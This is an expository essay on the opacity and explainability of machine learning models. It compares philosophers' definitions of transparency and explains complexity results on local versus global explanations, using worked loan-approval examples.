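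The flipped bit also shows that the word "decision" is ambiguous, because the lender's function gives "approve" for this applicant but the computer printed "refuse". Someone who knows the function can explain what the answer should have been, but would also need to know what happened during the run to explain what the computer did. People who explain a model's outputs normally assume that the computer calculated the function correctly.

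Creel objects to definitions of transparency that rest on following one path from input to output. A program might have many intricate paths and one simple one, such as one that immediately produces an error message. Being able to follow the simple path would hardly make the program transparent. She accepts that people can study the transparency of single predictions separately, but denies that it can substitute for the transparency of the model. She also thinks that being able to follow every path is not enough. The possible inputs are endless, so anyone who wants to predict how the program will treat new ones has to know how its parts work together.

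Creel's forms of transparency are levels of description (rules, code and physical execution), and at each level a person can ask about one case or about all of them. Functional transparency can therefore concern a single decision. Creel counts LIME's explanation of one medical diagnosis as a type of functional transparency, because it gives the high-level factors behind that diagnosis. Run transparency can also concern how a model behaves in general. In Creel's example, Google researchers generated images of what a network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell and found that arms came attached, perhaps because its training photographs had always shown someone lifting the weights. That could affect how the network processes any picture of a dumbbell.

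### Søgaard's test for sources of opacity

Creel describes what people may fail to know about a system. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, looks for the properties of neural networks that prevent people from knowing it. He calls a network *inference-opaque* when "expert humans cannot, upon inspection, say why, in general," it predicts a given output from a given input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data.

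The words "in general" mean that opacity is a property of the model, not of any one decision, so an expert who can explain one refusal, or even a hundred, has not shown that the model is transparent. But the phrase could mean either that the expert can explain the output for any input someone chooses, or that the expert can give a single account covering all inputs. The 20-test tree is transparent in the first sense and opaque in the second.

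To test whether a property is enough to cause opacity, Søgaard adds it to a clearly transparent model and sees whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the opposite test, which would remove a property from a network to see whether the network becomes transparent, because a network may have several sources of opacity and remain opaque after one is removed.

Søgaard's transparent models are small decision trees and small *naive Bayes* classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature is in each class, then combines the estimates as if the features were independent. Søgaard considers five properties of neural networks.

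| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | calculation with continuous values | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | outputs that are not a weighted sum of the inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | internal parameters with no defined meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | learning from the data bit by bit, in some order | no | yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

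Søgaard illustrates opacity from size with a classifier that decides whether film reviews are positive. A short review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a person can explain the result by saying that the four outweigh the two. A long enough review contains too many such words for anyone to keep in mind. He adds that most people would be lost in a decision tree with thousands or millions of nested conditions, so size alone can make even a tree opaque, as Lipton had also argued. Training such models need not be opaque, since each parameter of even a huge naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic that a person can calculate from the data.

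A long review makes a single decision hard to explain because every word may contribute to it. But a large tree may be hard to explain only as a whole, because each applicant may go through very few of its tests. Size is therefore enough to make a whole model opaque, but it makes single decisions opaque only if each decision takes more work as the model grows.

Continuity and nonlinearity do not distinguish opaque models from transparent ones, because some transparent models have these properties too. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities, and a small decision tree can follow a nonlinear rule and still be easy to read. Critics who attribute opacity to instrumentality say that a network's hidden units stand for nothing in the world. Søgaard compares these units to compound quantities such as mass, which is volume multiplied by density. A tree that tested an object's mass would be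 no harder to understand than one that tested its volume.

Incrementality contributes only to training-opacity. Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque, because their final values may depend on the order in which thousands of records arrived, and engineers do not normally save that order. How a network was trained does not affect its inference-opacity. Training starts from random weights, which could, by an extraordinary coincidence, match those of a fully trained network. The two networks would then be equally hard to understand, although one had not been trained.

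Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits that he cannot prove size is the only source of inference-opacity. A possible counterexample uses a formula that Stein and Raidl (2026) discuss for another purpose in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The formula replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Applying it ten times turns 0.51 into about 0.530, but 0.52 into about 0.996.

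Suppose a lender turned each application into such a number and approved those above 0.9. Anyone with a calculator could check a decision, but few people could tell from the rule which applicants it favours. Søgaard could reply that ten repetitions make the model large, as he says of long sequences of nonlinear steps. "Size" would then have to cover the length of a calculation as well as the number of parameters, which would make his hypothesis harder to refute.

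### The training process as a third candidate

The philosopher Boge had already divided opacity in a similar way. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and *what-opacity* concerns what it has learned. Greif describes how-opacity as ignorance of how a model operates, but Boge's definition, as quoted by Stein and Raidl, is about learning.

What-opacity resembles inference-opacity, but it concerns the patterns in the data that a network relies on rather than the steps from input to output. Researchers can investigate those patterns without looking inside the network. In an experiment that Boge discusses, physicists used a network to search for signs of a hypothetical particle. They removed information about measurable quantities from the data, one quantity at a time, and observed how far the network's performance fell. For one version of the particle,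 removing the mass left the network unable to distinguish signal from background. For another version, the network kept some of this ability until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. The physicists learned what the network relied on in general without retracing any individual classification.

Stein and Raidl treat the training process itself as opaque. They define *learning opacity* as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training, and of related phenomena such as how quickly training settles on a result. They attribute it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems, such as populations of predators and prey.

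The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Engineers draw the initial weights at random. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned with one version of the distribution but failed to converge with another. In another experiment, the choice of distribution changed the error on new data by up to 12%.

Feedback between the weights is another source of difficulty. In its simplest form, training adjusts each weight wᵢ by the rule

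new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε · gᵢ(w)

where ε sets the size of the steps and gᵢ(w) measures how much the error would change if wᵢ changed slightly. That measure depends on w, the full set of weights, so adjusting one weight can alter the next adjustment to all the others.

Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which an imperceptible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

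Stein and Raidl conclude from this that learning opacity is not due to lack of access or to cognitive limits. The evidence supports their claim about access, because researchers who have the learning algorithm, the data and the code still struggle to predict how training will go. They disagree with Søgaard, who holds that anyone who has a network's training history has access to what led the network to its function. A complete history would show every adjustment to the weights, but not what would have happened from a different starting point, and knowing that is part of what Stein and Raidl mean by understanding.

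Their claim about cognitive limits is less convincing. One of the main problems they describe is that researchers cannot anticipate the effects of a choice without running the calculation, but a being with much greater powers of calculation might be able to anticipate them.

Questions about training can concern one decision or the whole model. An applicant refused a loan might want to know which past borrowers led the network to refuse her, while an auditor might want to know how the loan records shaped the model. Søgaard compares two ways a doctor could justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with identical symptoms. He considers explanations by past cases generally unreliable for neural networks. If engineers train two networks on the same data in the same order but start them from different random weights, different records will influence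 them.

### Opaque to whom

Zednik argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, and that people in different roles need to know different elements. His example is a system that scores loan risk. The teller who enters the data needs to know that dates of birth are written as YYYYMMDD. The employee who makes the final decision needs to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An applicant needs to know the factors behind her own result, and a regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to associate foreign birth with risk. An engineer who wants to correct that fault needs to know which internal variables produce it.

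Some of these people have no need to look inside the system. Zednik separates the question of *what* a system does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, from *why* it does it, which he takes to be about the features of the world that its behaviour tracks. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from a sunny day and those of enemy tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire would need to know this, and a list of the network's weights would not help.

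Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, reject the common assumption that models such as decision trees are transparent by nature. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a tree as opaque as a neural network, since neither describes the mechanism. But scientists who model human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based systems, because the networks can show how something built like a brain might carry out the task.

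The biologist's complaint differs from an auditor's. She does not understand the disease, even though she may be able to follow the tree perfectly well. Facchini and Termine use *access opacity* for difficulty in understanding how a system works and *link opacity* for a lack of information about the thing it models. Without that distinction, people could call a model opaque whenever it left any of their questions unanswered.

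Müller also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and classifies it by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is *shallow* if the people affected do not know how a system reached its output but the company could find out and tell them. It is *standard* if the company's experts do not know either, and *deep* if the experts could not possibly know. Müller's discussion of deep opacity mainly concerns data. No one can say everything a set of personal records might reveal about someone, because future methods may extract more from it, especially in combination with other records.

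Greif asks whether opacity belongs to systems or to the situation of the people who use them. He identifies two sources of opacity. One is complexity, which people can sometimes reduce, and the other is that computers use the same few operations to model anything. Greif compares the elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which represent nothing until they are part of a word, whereas a single brushstroke in a painting may represent an object. A person could understand every operation in the model and still not know what the whole represents.

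Opacity can depend on both the system and the situation. How opaque a decision tree is depends on the number of tests in it and on who is reading it, just as whether a suitcase is too heavy depends on its weight and on who has to carry it. Søgaard can be right that size causes opacity, and Zednik that opacity is relative to people, because models vary in size far more than people vary in memory, and nobody can keep a million unrelated tests in mind.

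### How far the dispute is verbal

Suppose a lender publishes its 20-test tree, which it built with a standard method that does not depend on the order of the records. An analyst has just traced one applicant's path through the tree. Every row describes this same situation, but the verdict depends on the definition.

| Definition | Is the tree opaque to the analyst? |
|---|---|
| Humphreys, if the process is one run | no |
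| Humphreys, if the process is the whole procedure | yes |
| Creel, functional | yes |
| Creel, run | no, provided she also knows that the hardware worked |
| Søgaard, inference | yes |
| Søgaard, training | no |
| Zednik | depends on what she needs to know |

These philosophers could agree on every fact about the tree and still disagree about whether to call it opaque. That part of the dispute is verbal, and they could settle it by dropping the word "opaque" and saying who knows what. For example, they could say that the analyst knows why the lender refused this applicant but cannot describe how the tree treats applicants in general.

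Other disagreements would remain after the change of wording. A small model that experts could not explain would disprove Søgaard's hypothesis about small models. His dispute with Stein and Raidl is about whether a complete record of training would be enough for people to understand it. Researchers could investigate this by giving experts such records and asking them to predict what happens when the starting weights change. Another disagreement, over whose ignorance matters, is moral and political. A lender that can explain every refusal but cannot describe its own policy may satisfy its applicants but not its auditors, and a definition of "opaque" cannot settle whether the lender should keep using the model.

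Creel's claim that no form of transparency guarantees another also holds for decisions and models, but less strongly when going from the model to its decisions. Someone who knows a lender's complete rule can work out the reason for any decision, unless the hardware failed or the record was wrong. Working out the rule from explained decisions may require an explanation for every kind of applicant, which means eight explanations with three yes/no features and could mean more than a million with 20.

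## Whether explaining one decision requires understanding the model

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can understand why a lender rejected one application while knowing little about how it treats other applicants. If so, a company could explain decisions one at a time and leave its model opaque. Otherwise, an explanation of a single decision is only as good as the understanding of the model behind it.

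### Páez's argument from what-if questions

The fullest argument that the two go together is by Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which appeared in 2019. He starts from two kinds of understanding that philosophers usually keep apart. *Understanding-why* concerns a single fact, such as why a lender refused an applicant. *Objectual understanding* concerns a whole system, such as a lending model, and consists in grasping how its parts depend on one another. Páez argues that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a smaller scale:

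1. A person can know why something happens without understanding why. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows the cause but doesn't understand it.
2. What this person lacks is the ability to answer what-if questions, such as what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures.
3. Answering such questions takes knowledge of the larger system, here the atmosphere.
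4. For a decision, the larger system is the model that made it.
5. Understanding a decision therefore takes "some degree of objectual understanding of the model".

Requiring "some degree" of understanding of the model could mean either of two things. The *weak dependence claim* is that understanding a decision takes some general knowledge of the model, while the *strong dependence claim* is that it takes an understanding of the whole model. Páez's five steps lead only to the weak claim.

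Páez also argues, more specifically, that people need a simpler model that approximates a deep neural network, because nobody can grasp the network directly. In his abstract, he calls such approximations a necessary condition for explaining decisions after the fact, but in his conclusion he calls them only the best available approach. Even the stricter version falls short of the strong claim, because he accepts that many approximations hold only for a limited range of inputs.

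Instead of approximating a model, one can change its inputs and see how the output changes. Páez thinks this gives only *functional* understanding, a grasp of which inputs go with which outputs. He considers the resulting generalisations poorly supported, since they rest on a few trials and may fail on new kinds of data. He accepts that accurate recommendations, without deeper understanding, may be enough for the owners and users of a film recommendation system, though not for its developers.

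This problem is more serious when there are more possible cases. The lending model in the earlier example has only eight kinds of applicant, so anyone who tried all eight would know the whole function without looking inside the model. With 20 yes/no features, changing each one in turn would test only 20 of the 1,048,575 alternatives to the applicant's actual record, and Páez's doubts would be justified.

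### How much of the model one refusal reveals

The applicant in that example had no steady income, no guarantor and one past default. Suppose the lender tells her, "You had no steady income and no guarantor." If these two facts were sufficient for the refusal, the lender must also refuse people who lack both but have never defaulted. The explanation therefore covers applicants without a past default as well as those who, like her, have one.

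We can measure how much she has learned by counting the models that remain possible. With eight kinds of applicant, each approved or refused, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. Knowing that the two facts suffice settles two of the eight decisions and leaves 2⁶ = 64 models. If she also learns that a steady income would have got her the loan, and that a guarantor would have too, that settles two more decisions and leaves 2⁴ = 16 models.

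She can now answer any what-if question about a single change to her record, but she still cannot tell which of the 16 models the lender uses. One of them refuses everyone who has both a steady income and a guarantor, and another lends only to people with a past default. An auditor would want to know if the lender used either of these, but her explanation would be true in both cases.

This example supports the weak claim. Whether the lender gives the applicant a sufficient reason or a list of changes that would have helped, she learns how the model treats someone else. If the lender said nothing about any other case, it could only repeat that it had refused her. The main exception is a record of every calculation in her case, which Creel calls run transparency, but Creel denies that such a record shows why a neural network gave its answer.

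The strong claim fails in the same example, because the applicant understands why she was refused but knows only half of the model's answers. She also doesn't need to know anything about the model beforehand, because the explanation gives her the general knowledge she needs. That knowledge can be extensive. In a model with 20 yes/no features, a sufficient reason that uses two of them determines the model's answer for a quarter of all possible applicants.

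### Rudin's argument from disagreement

All this assumes that the explanation is true. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If the original is still needed, the explanation must disagree with it on some inputs. Someone facing a single decision usually can't tell whether it involves one of those inputs, so they can't safely rely on the explanation. The paper concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

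The earlier surrogate, "approve if there is a steady income", correctly predicts that the applicant is refused, but it suggests that only her income mattered, when a guarantor would also have been enough. Checking that a surrogate agrees with the model about a particular person therefore does not show that it gives the right reason.

However, Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to replace the entire model. "No steady income and no guarantor" could not replace the lender's model, because it does not cover the other six kinds of applicant, but it is still a completely accurate reason for the refusal. The argument is a good reason to distrust unchecked surrogates, but it does not show that people must understand a whole model before they can explain one of its decisions.

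Using an interpretable model avoids the need for a separate explanation that might be wrong. But a type of model known for being readable may still be hard to understand. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree learning the boundary y = x. The tree breaks this simple idea into so many if-then rules that a person would learn no more from them than from a neural network's weights.

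Suppose a lender approves anyone whose monthly income exceeds their monthly outgoings, and both amounts are multiples of 100 from 100 to 10,000. A decision tree that compares one amount at a time with a fixed threshold needs at least 199 endpoints to reproduce this rule. An applicant who follows her path through the tree might learn that she was approved because her income was above 5,200 and her outgoings were below 5,000. That reason would be true and sufficient, but she could easily miss the one-line rule behind it.

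### Fleisher's reply to the charge of rationalisation

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends post-hoc explanations and defines explainability in terms of individual decisions. He calls a model *interpretable* to people who can understand the model well enough, and *explainable* to people who have an explanation that puts them in a position to understand why it made the decision it did. A neural network could therefore be explainable to a loan applicant without being interpretable to anyone.

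His main target is what he calls the *rationalisation objection*. Babic and colleagues had argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations in medicine are "fool's gold", because the reasons they offer may have nothing to do with what caused the output. People would then believe that they understood the system when they did not. Fleisher restates the objection as an argument:

1. A post-hoc explanation does not compute the same function as the original model.
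2. It is not perfectly faithful to the original model.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
4. Post-hoc explanations therefore do not give a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists gain understanding from models with the same defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. A student who learns this law comes to understand something about gases, even though the molecules do interact and a more accurate equation accounts for this. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

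Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*. Fleisher argues that LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour near one input, relies on them too. The sum is easy to read, sets the weights of unimportant features to zero, and concentrates on the small changes a person is most likely to make.

The comparison shows that an explanation can be inaccurate in places and still give understanding, but not that any particular explanation does. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, but a loan applicant seldom knows when her explanation does. The stricter lender, which also refuses everyone with a past default, would refuse an applicant with a clean record but no income or guarantor. Adding a default to her record would not change the decision, so an explanation based on single changes would give defaults a weight of zero. If she found a guarantor and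 then missed a payment, thinking that defaults did not matter, the lender would refuse her again. To use the explanation safely, she would need to know where it stops being true, which is general knowledge of the model.

Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about the same decision, that some can be manipulated, and that successful uses may be rare at present. But he claims that nothing rules out success in principle. He also sets a limit on idealisation when a lender owes an applicant a justification. If the lender blames her low income but something else drove the decision, it has not given her the explanation she was owed.

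Fleisher's view of understanding is closer to Páez's than his definition of "explainable" suggests. He holds that an explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. On his view, a person understands a decision only if they can use that information. A regularity covers more than one case, so anyone who meets this standard knows something general about the model. Fleisher describes Páez's arguments as complementary to his own.

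### Zerilli's comparison with human decisions

Another defence of explaining single decisions starts from how people explain their own decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the majority's two or three main reasons, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that a model doing a job that people used to do should, by default, meet the same standard. He adds that the human brain is at least as hard to inspect as a neural network.

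People normally explain their actions by citing beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict its behaviour. Zerilli recommends this for machine learning, without claiming that models literally believe anything. He imagines a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. An observer might attribute to it the rule that someone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale is high risk. With a few such rules, the observer could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a level-7 offence would get a low score.

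Zerilli thinks that an explanation of this kind is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, if it is brief and allows reliable predictions. The predictions must be much better than chance and extend to inputs new to the model. Anyone who can predict the scores of new prisoners knows something general about the tool, so Zerilli's standard also implies the weak claim, but he rejects the demand for a complete account of the tool's workings. He accepts that people need a deeper account when a short one leads to poor predictions, when the system malfunctions, or when it relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of.

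One of Zerilli's own examples suggests that predicting a tool's scores well may be too low a standard for an explanation. Suppose a tool uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might still predict the scores well. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real connection. But a prisoner who wanted to contest his score would need to know which factors the tool used. Otherwise he could complain that it used his race and lose, when he might have won a complaint about the weight it gave to old convictions.

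*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* rejects the comparison with human reasons more directly. Some philosophers hold that a person's reasons are states of mind that lead to action, and it is unclear what in a black box could count as regarding something as a reason. Others hold that giving reasons means showing a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view, which explanation methods do not do. If the paper is right, the applicant can still learn from the lender's explanation which facts produced her refusal, but the lender's staff would have to give the reasons for having such a policy.

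Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* also criticises a proposal by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, who want AI systems to give reasons so that the people using them can take responsibility. It recounts their example of a hiring system that ranks a Black woman last, possibly because of her race and sex. If a manager saw an explanation that revealed this and rejected her anyway, he could be directly responsible for the decision. This argument only requires that the manager have accurate information about what lowered her ranking, not that the system have reasons of its own.

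### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) applies the comparison with people to doctors. Doctors' explanations often do not match the mental process that led to a diagnosis, yet colleagues and patients rely on them. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold explanations of AI systems to a higher standard.

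They also cite evidence that explanations have practical benefits. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the regions that had influenced its prediction than when they used the black box alone. The highlighting made experts more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In a study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

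The second result is more relevant to understanding. Hatherley and colleagues infer that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system, which is again general knowledge of the model. The highlighting may have improved accuracy simply by showing the radiologists where to look again, which would still be useful. Boge argues that the ultimate aim of using explanations in medical practice may be to save lives, which people could do without understanding much about the model.

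Hatherley and colleagues also point out a limit of explanations that do not give the actual reason for a decision. They describe a manager who cites the budget when he turns down a technical upgrade, but is really worried about his own role. The budget may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, a loan applicant might be told that she was refused because she lacked steady work. If that sensible-sounding explanation had nothing to do with the refusal, she could spend a year finding steady work without changing the outcome.

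### Páez's later position

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez (2024) proposes giving up the word "explanation" in favour of "understandable AI". He is replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued in 2021 that complexity never makes something unexplainable. They say one could explain a neural network's classification of an image by listing all the network's weights and the values of the image, then deducing the output. Such an explanation of one decision would contain the whole model, as the strong claim requires.

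Páez replies that nobody can say what the weights mean in terms of the original features or verify the weights in the hidden layers. He is right that a list of weights would not help anyone understand the decision, but anyone with access to the network can read and check every weight. Páez points out that many different sets of weights can predict equally well. This shows that the training data do not determine the weights, but people can still look them up. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more hopeful, holding that trained networks already contain explanations that researchers can uncover by studying the networks' internal computations.

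Páez now asks whether people can use what they have learned, rather than whether the explanation is true. They might use it to answer what-if questions or to improve a system. He recommends surrogates for the whole model, such as short lists of rules, over explanations of single decisions, which can change drastically when the input changes slightly. A survey also found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one popular kind of single-decision explanation had tested it on users. His deeper objection is that telling people how to change an output does not tell them why it changes. He quotes another philosopher, Stefan Buijsman, who thinks what-if statements help only when they suggest a reasonable generalisation.

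This is a good argument for giving people generalisations, but a generalisation need not cover the whole model. "Either a steady income or a guarantor would have been enough" is already a generalisation. An applicant who finds a guarantor, reapplies and gets the loan has understood her refusal well enough by Páez's own test of successful use. A surrogate of the whole model, such as "Approve if there is a steady income", might serve her worse, because it could send her looking for a job when her brother was willing to guarantee the loan.

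Páez also wants surrogates to be "causal enough" to show how features depend on one another in the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give a reason to doubt that imitating a model can show this. Researchers test a model by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and test an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither test shows whether the model works the same way as the thing it predicts. A perfect surrogate for an accurate lending model would show that the lender counts steady income, but not that getting a job makes anyone more likely to repay. Scientists would need other evidence for that, such as an experiment.

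*Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that explanations of AI models can contribute to genuine scientific understanding if researchers make them testable. A lender can also test the explanation that its model refused an application because the applicant had no income and no guarantor. It can rerun the application with a guarantor added and see whether the decision changes. To confirm that having no income and no guarantor was sufficient for the refusal, it also has to try every combination of the other features, unless someone can prove the result from the structure of the model. That takes one extra run if the model has three yes/no features in total, and 262,143 if it has 20.

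## Proofs about explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

A computer can sometimes confirm an explanation by using the model's structure instead of trying every combination of features. How much work this saves depends on the type of model and on whether the explanation covers one decision or all of them. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both cases, including some in which the whole model is easier to explain than a single decision.

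Barceló and colleagues proposed in 2020 to use this kind of result as a measure of interpretability. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) summarise the proposal as calling a model interpretable if a computer can find explanations of it efficiently, and uninterpretable otherwise. The measure applies to a type of model, such as decision trees, and to one precisely defined kind of explanation at a time. One type has more *computational interpretability* than another if finding that kind of explanation for it belongs to an easier class of problems. A type of model can therefore be more interpretable than another for one kind of explanation and less interpretable for a different kind. Most of the early theorems were about single decisions, and Bassan and colleagues added matching results for whole models.

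### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason fixes the output, so it explains why the model gave that output. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose change can alter the output, so it explains why the model did not give a different one. Both have a local form, for one decision, and a global form, for the whole model.

Let f be the model, x one applicant's record, S a set of features and R the remaining features. For a second record z, z_S = x_S means that z matches x on every feature in S, and z_R = x_R means that z matches x on every feature in R.

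| Kind of reason | What must hold for S |
|---|---|
| Local sufficient | f(z) = f(x) for every z with z_S = x_S |
| Global sufficient | f(z) = f(x) for every x and every z with z_S = x_S |
| Local contrastive | f(z) ≠ f(x) for at least one z with z_R = x_R |
| Global contrastive | for every x, f(z) ≠ f(x) for at least one z with z_R = x_R |

Researchers usually want a reason that is *minimal*, meaning no feature can be dropped without making the reason insufficient, or *smallest*, meaning no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady income, or both a guarantor and savings. For an applicant with all three, income alone is a minimal sufficient reason, and so are the guarantor and savings together, but only income is the smallest, because it is a single feature.

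The original lending model approves anyone with a steady income (I) or a guarantor (G) and ignores past defaults (D). Its minimal reasons, listed below, are the same whether or not the applicant has defaulted.

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1, G = 1 | approve | {I} and {G} | {I, G} |
| I = 1, G = 0 | approve | {I} | {I} |
| I = 0, G = 1 | approve | {G} | {G} |
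| I = 0, G = 0 | refuse | {I, G} | {I} and {G} |
| Whole model | | {I, G} | {I, G} |

The applicant with both an income and a guarantor has two minimal sufficient reasons, and neither is better than the other. The whole model has only one minimal sufficient reason, {I, G}. Because D is in none of these sets, it is redundant for every applicant, and an auditor who asked whether the lender punishes old defaults would learn that it does not.

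A global sufficient reason lists the features that can affect the output but doesn't show the auditor how they combine. Of the 256 possible models with three yes/no features, ten use exactly I and G. All ten have the same global sufficient reason, even though one approves only people with both an income and a guarantor, and another approves only people with neither. Theorems about finding such a reason therefore concern something much weaker than model-level transparency.

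### P, NP, coNP and the level above

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows as the input gets larger. A problem is in P if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a tree's decision has a sufficient reason with at most three features. If it does, those features are the evidence, because a computer can quickly check whether they are sufficient for the tree's decision.

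A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence of this kind. An example is whether three particular features are sufficient for a neural network's decision. If they are not, a single record that matches on all three but gets a different output proves it.

Suppose someone asks whether a neural network's decision has any sufficient reason with at most three features. Three features could again serve as evidence for "yes", but checking them is the coNP problem from the last paragraph. This question belongs to Σ₂ᴾ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer could check in polynomial time if it got instant answers to coNP questions.

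A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A polynomial method for one NP-complete problem would give polynomial methods for every problem in NP. Most theorists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

### Many local reasons and one global reason

Bassan and colleagues prove that every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. If some pair shared no feature, someone could alter the decision on an applicant by changing only features outside the global reason, so that reason would not be sufficient. By the same argument, every global contrastive reason shares a feature with every local sufficient reason.

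It follows that the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest set containing at least one feature from every local contrastive reason of every applicant. In the lending example the contrastive reasons are {I}, {G} and {I, G}, so the set must be {I, G}. The refused applicant's own contrastive reasons already show that I and G both matter, but showing that D doesn't matter also requires the reasons for every other kind of applicant. Explanations of single decisions can therefore be combined into this global explanation, but in general only if the collection is complete.

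Bassan and colleagues also prove that a model whose output is not always the same has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and records x and z match on the features that S and T share. Then there is a third record w that matches x on S and z on T. Since S is sufficient, f(x) = f(w), and since T is sufficient, f(w) = f(z). The shared features are therefore sufficient too, so S and T can both be minimal only if they are the same set.

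The argument fails for a single decision. For the applicant with both an income and a guarantor, {I} and {G} are sufficient reasons that share no features. {G} is sufficient only for people who have a guarantor, and the record w might not include one.

A single decision can have an enormous number of local reasons. Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 tests. An applicant who passes all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons, since any 10 of her passes would have been enough. The lender's model has only one minimal global reason, the full set of 20 tests. Bassan and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of minimal local reasons grows about as fast as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

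### Why the order reverses

The next table shows how hard it is to find a smallest sufficient reason, according to Bassan and colleagues' paper. Some of the local results come from earlier work, including that of Barceló and colleagues.

| Type of model | One decision (local) | Whole model (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | P |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

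Linear models are easier to explain one decision at a time, and the other two are easier to explain as a whole.

Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a job, 4 for a guarantor, 3 for savings and 1 for a telephone, and approves anyone with at least 7. For an applicant who has all four, a sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees approval whatever the others are. A computer can find a smallest one by adding her features, starting with those worth the most points, until they total at least 7. The job gives only 5 points, so no single feature is enough, but the job and the guarantor together give 9. Even with thousands of features, this takes little more than sorting a list.

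The global question is whether a feature ever changes a decision. The telephone would matter only to someone with exactly 6 points from the other features. But 5, 4 and 3 can add up only to 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 or 12, so the telephone never changes a decision, despite its positive weight. Finding this out requires knowing which totals the other weights can reach, which is a version of subset sum, a well-known hard problem. Bassan and colleagues take the result as support for an earlier suggestion that a linear model's weights help to explain its decisions but not necessarily its overall behaviour.

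However, the difficulty arises only when the weights have many digits. If each of 20 yes/no features is worth a whole number of points up to 100, no total can exceed 2,000, and a computer can list every possible total. An ordinary bank scorecard would therefore be easy to check this way.

With a decision tree, a computer can test whether a set of features is a global reason by comparing every pair of paths that end in different answers. The two paths in each pair must differ on at least one feature in the set. The lending tree has one path to refusal, "no guarantor, no steady income". It differs from the approval path "guarantor" only on G, and from the approval path "no guarantor, steady income" only on I, so the set must include both features. A tree with 1,000 endpoints has at most 499,500 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly.

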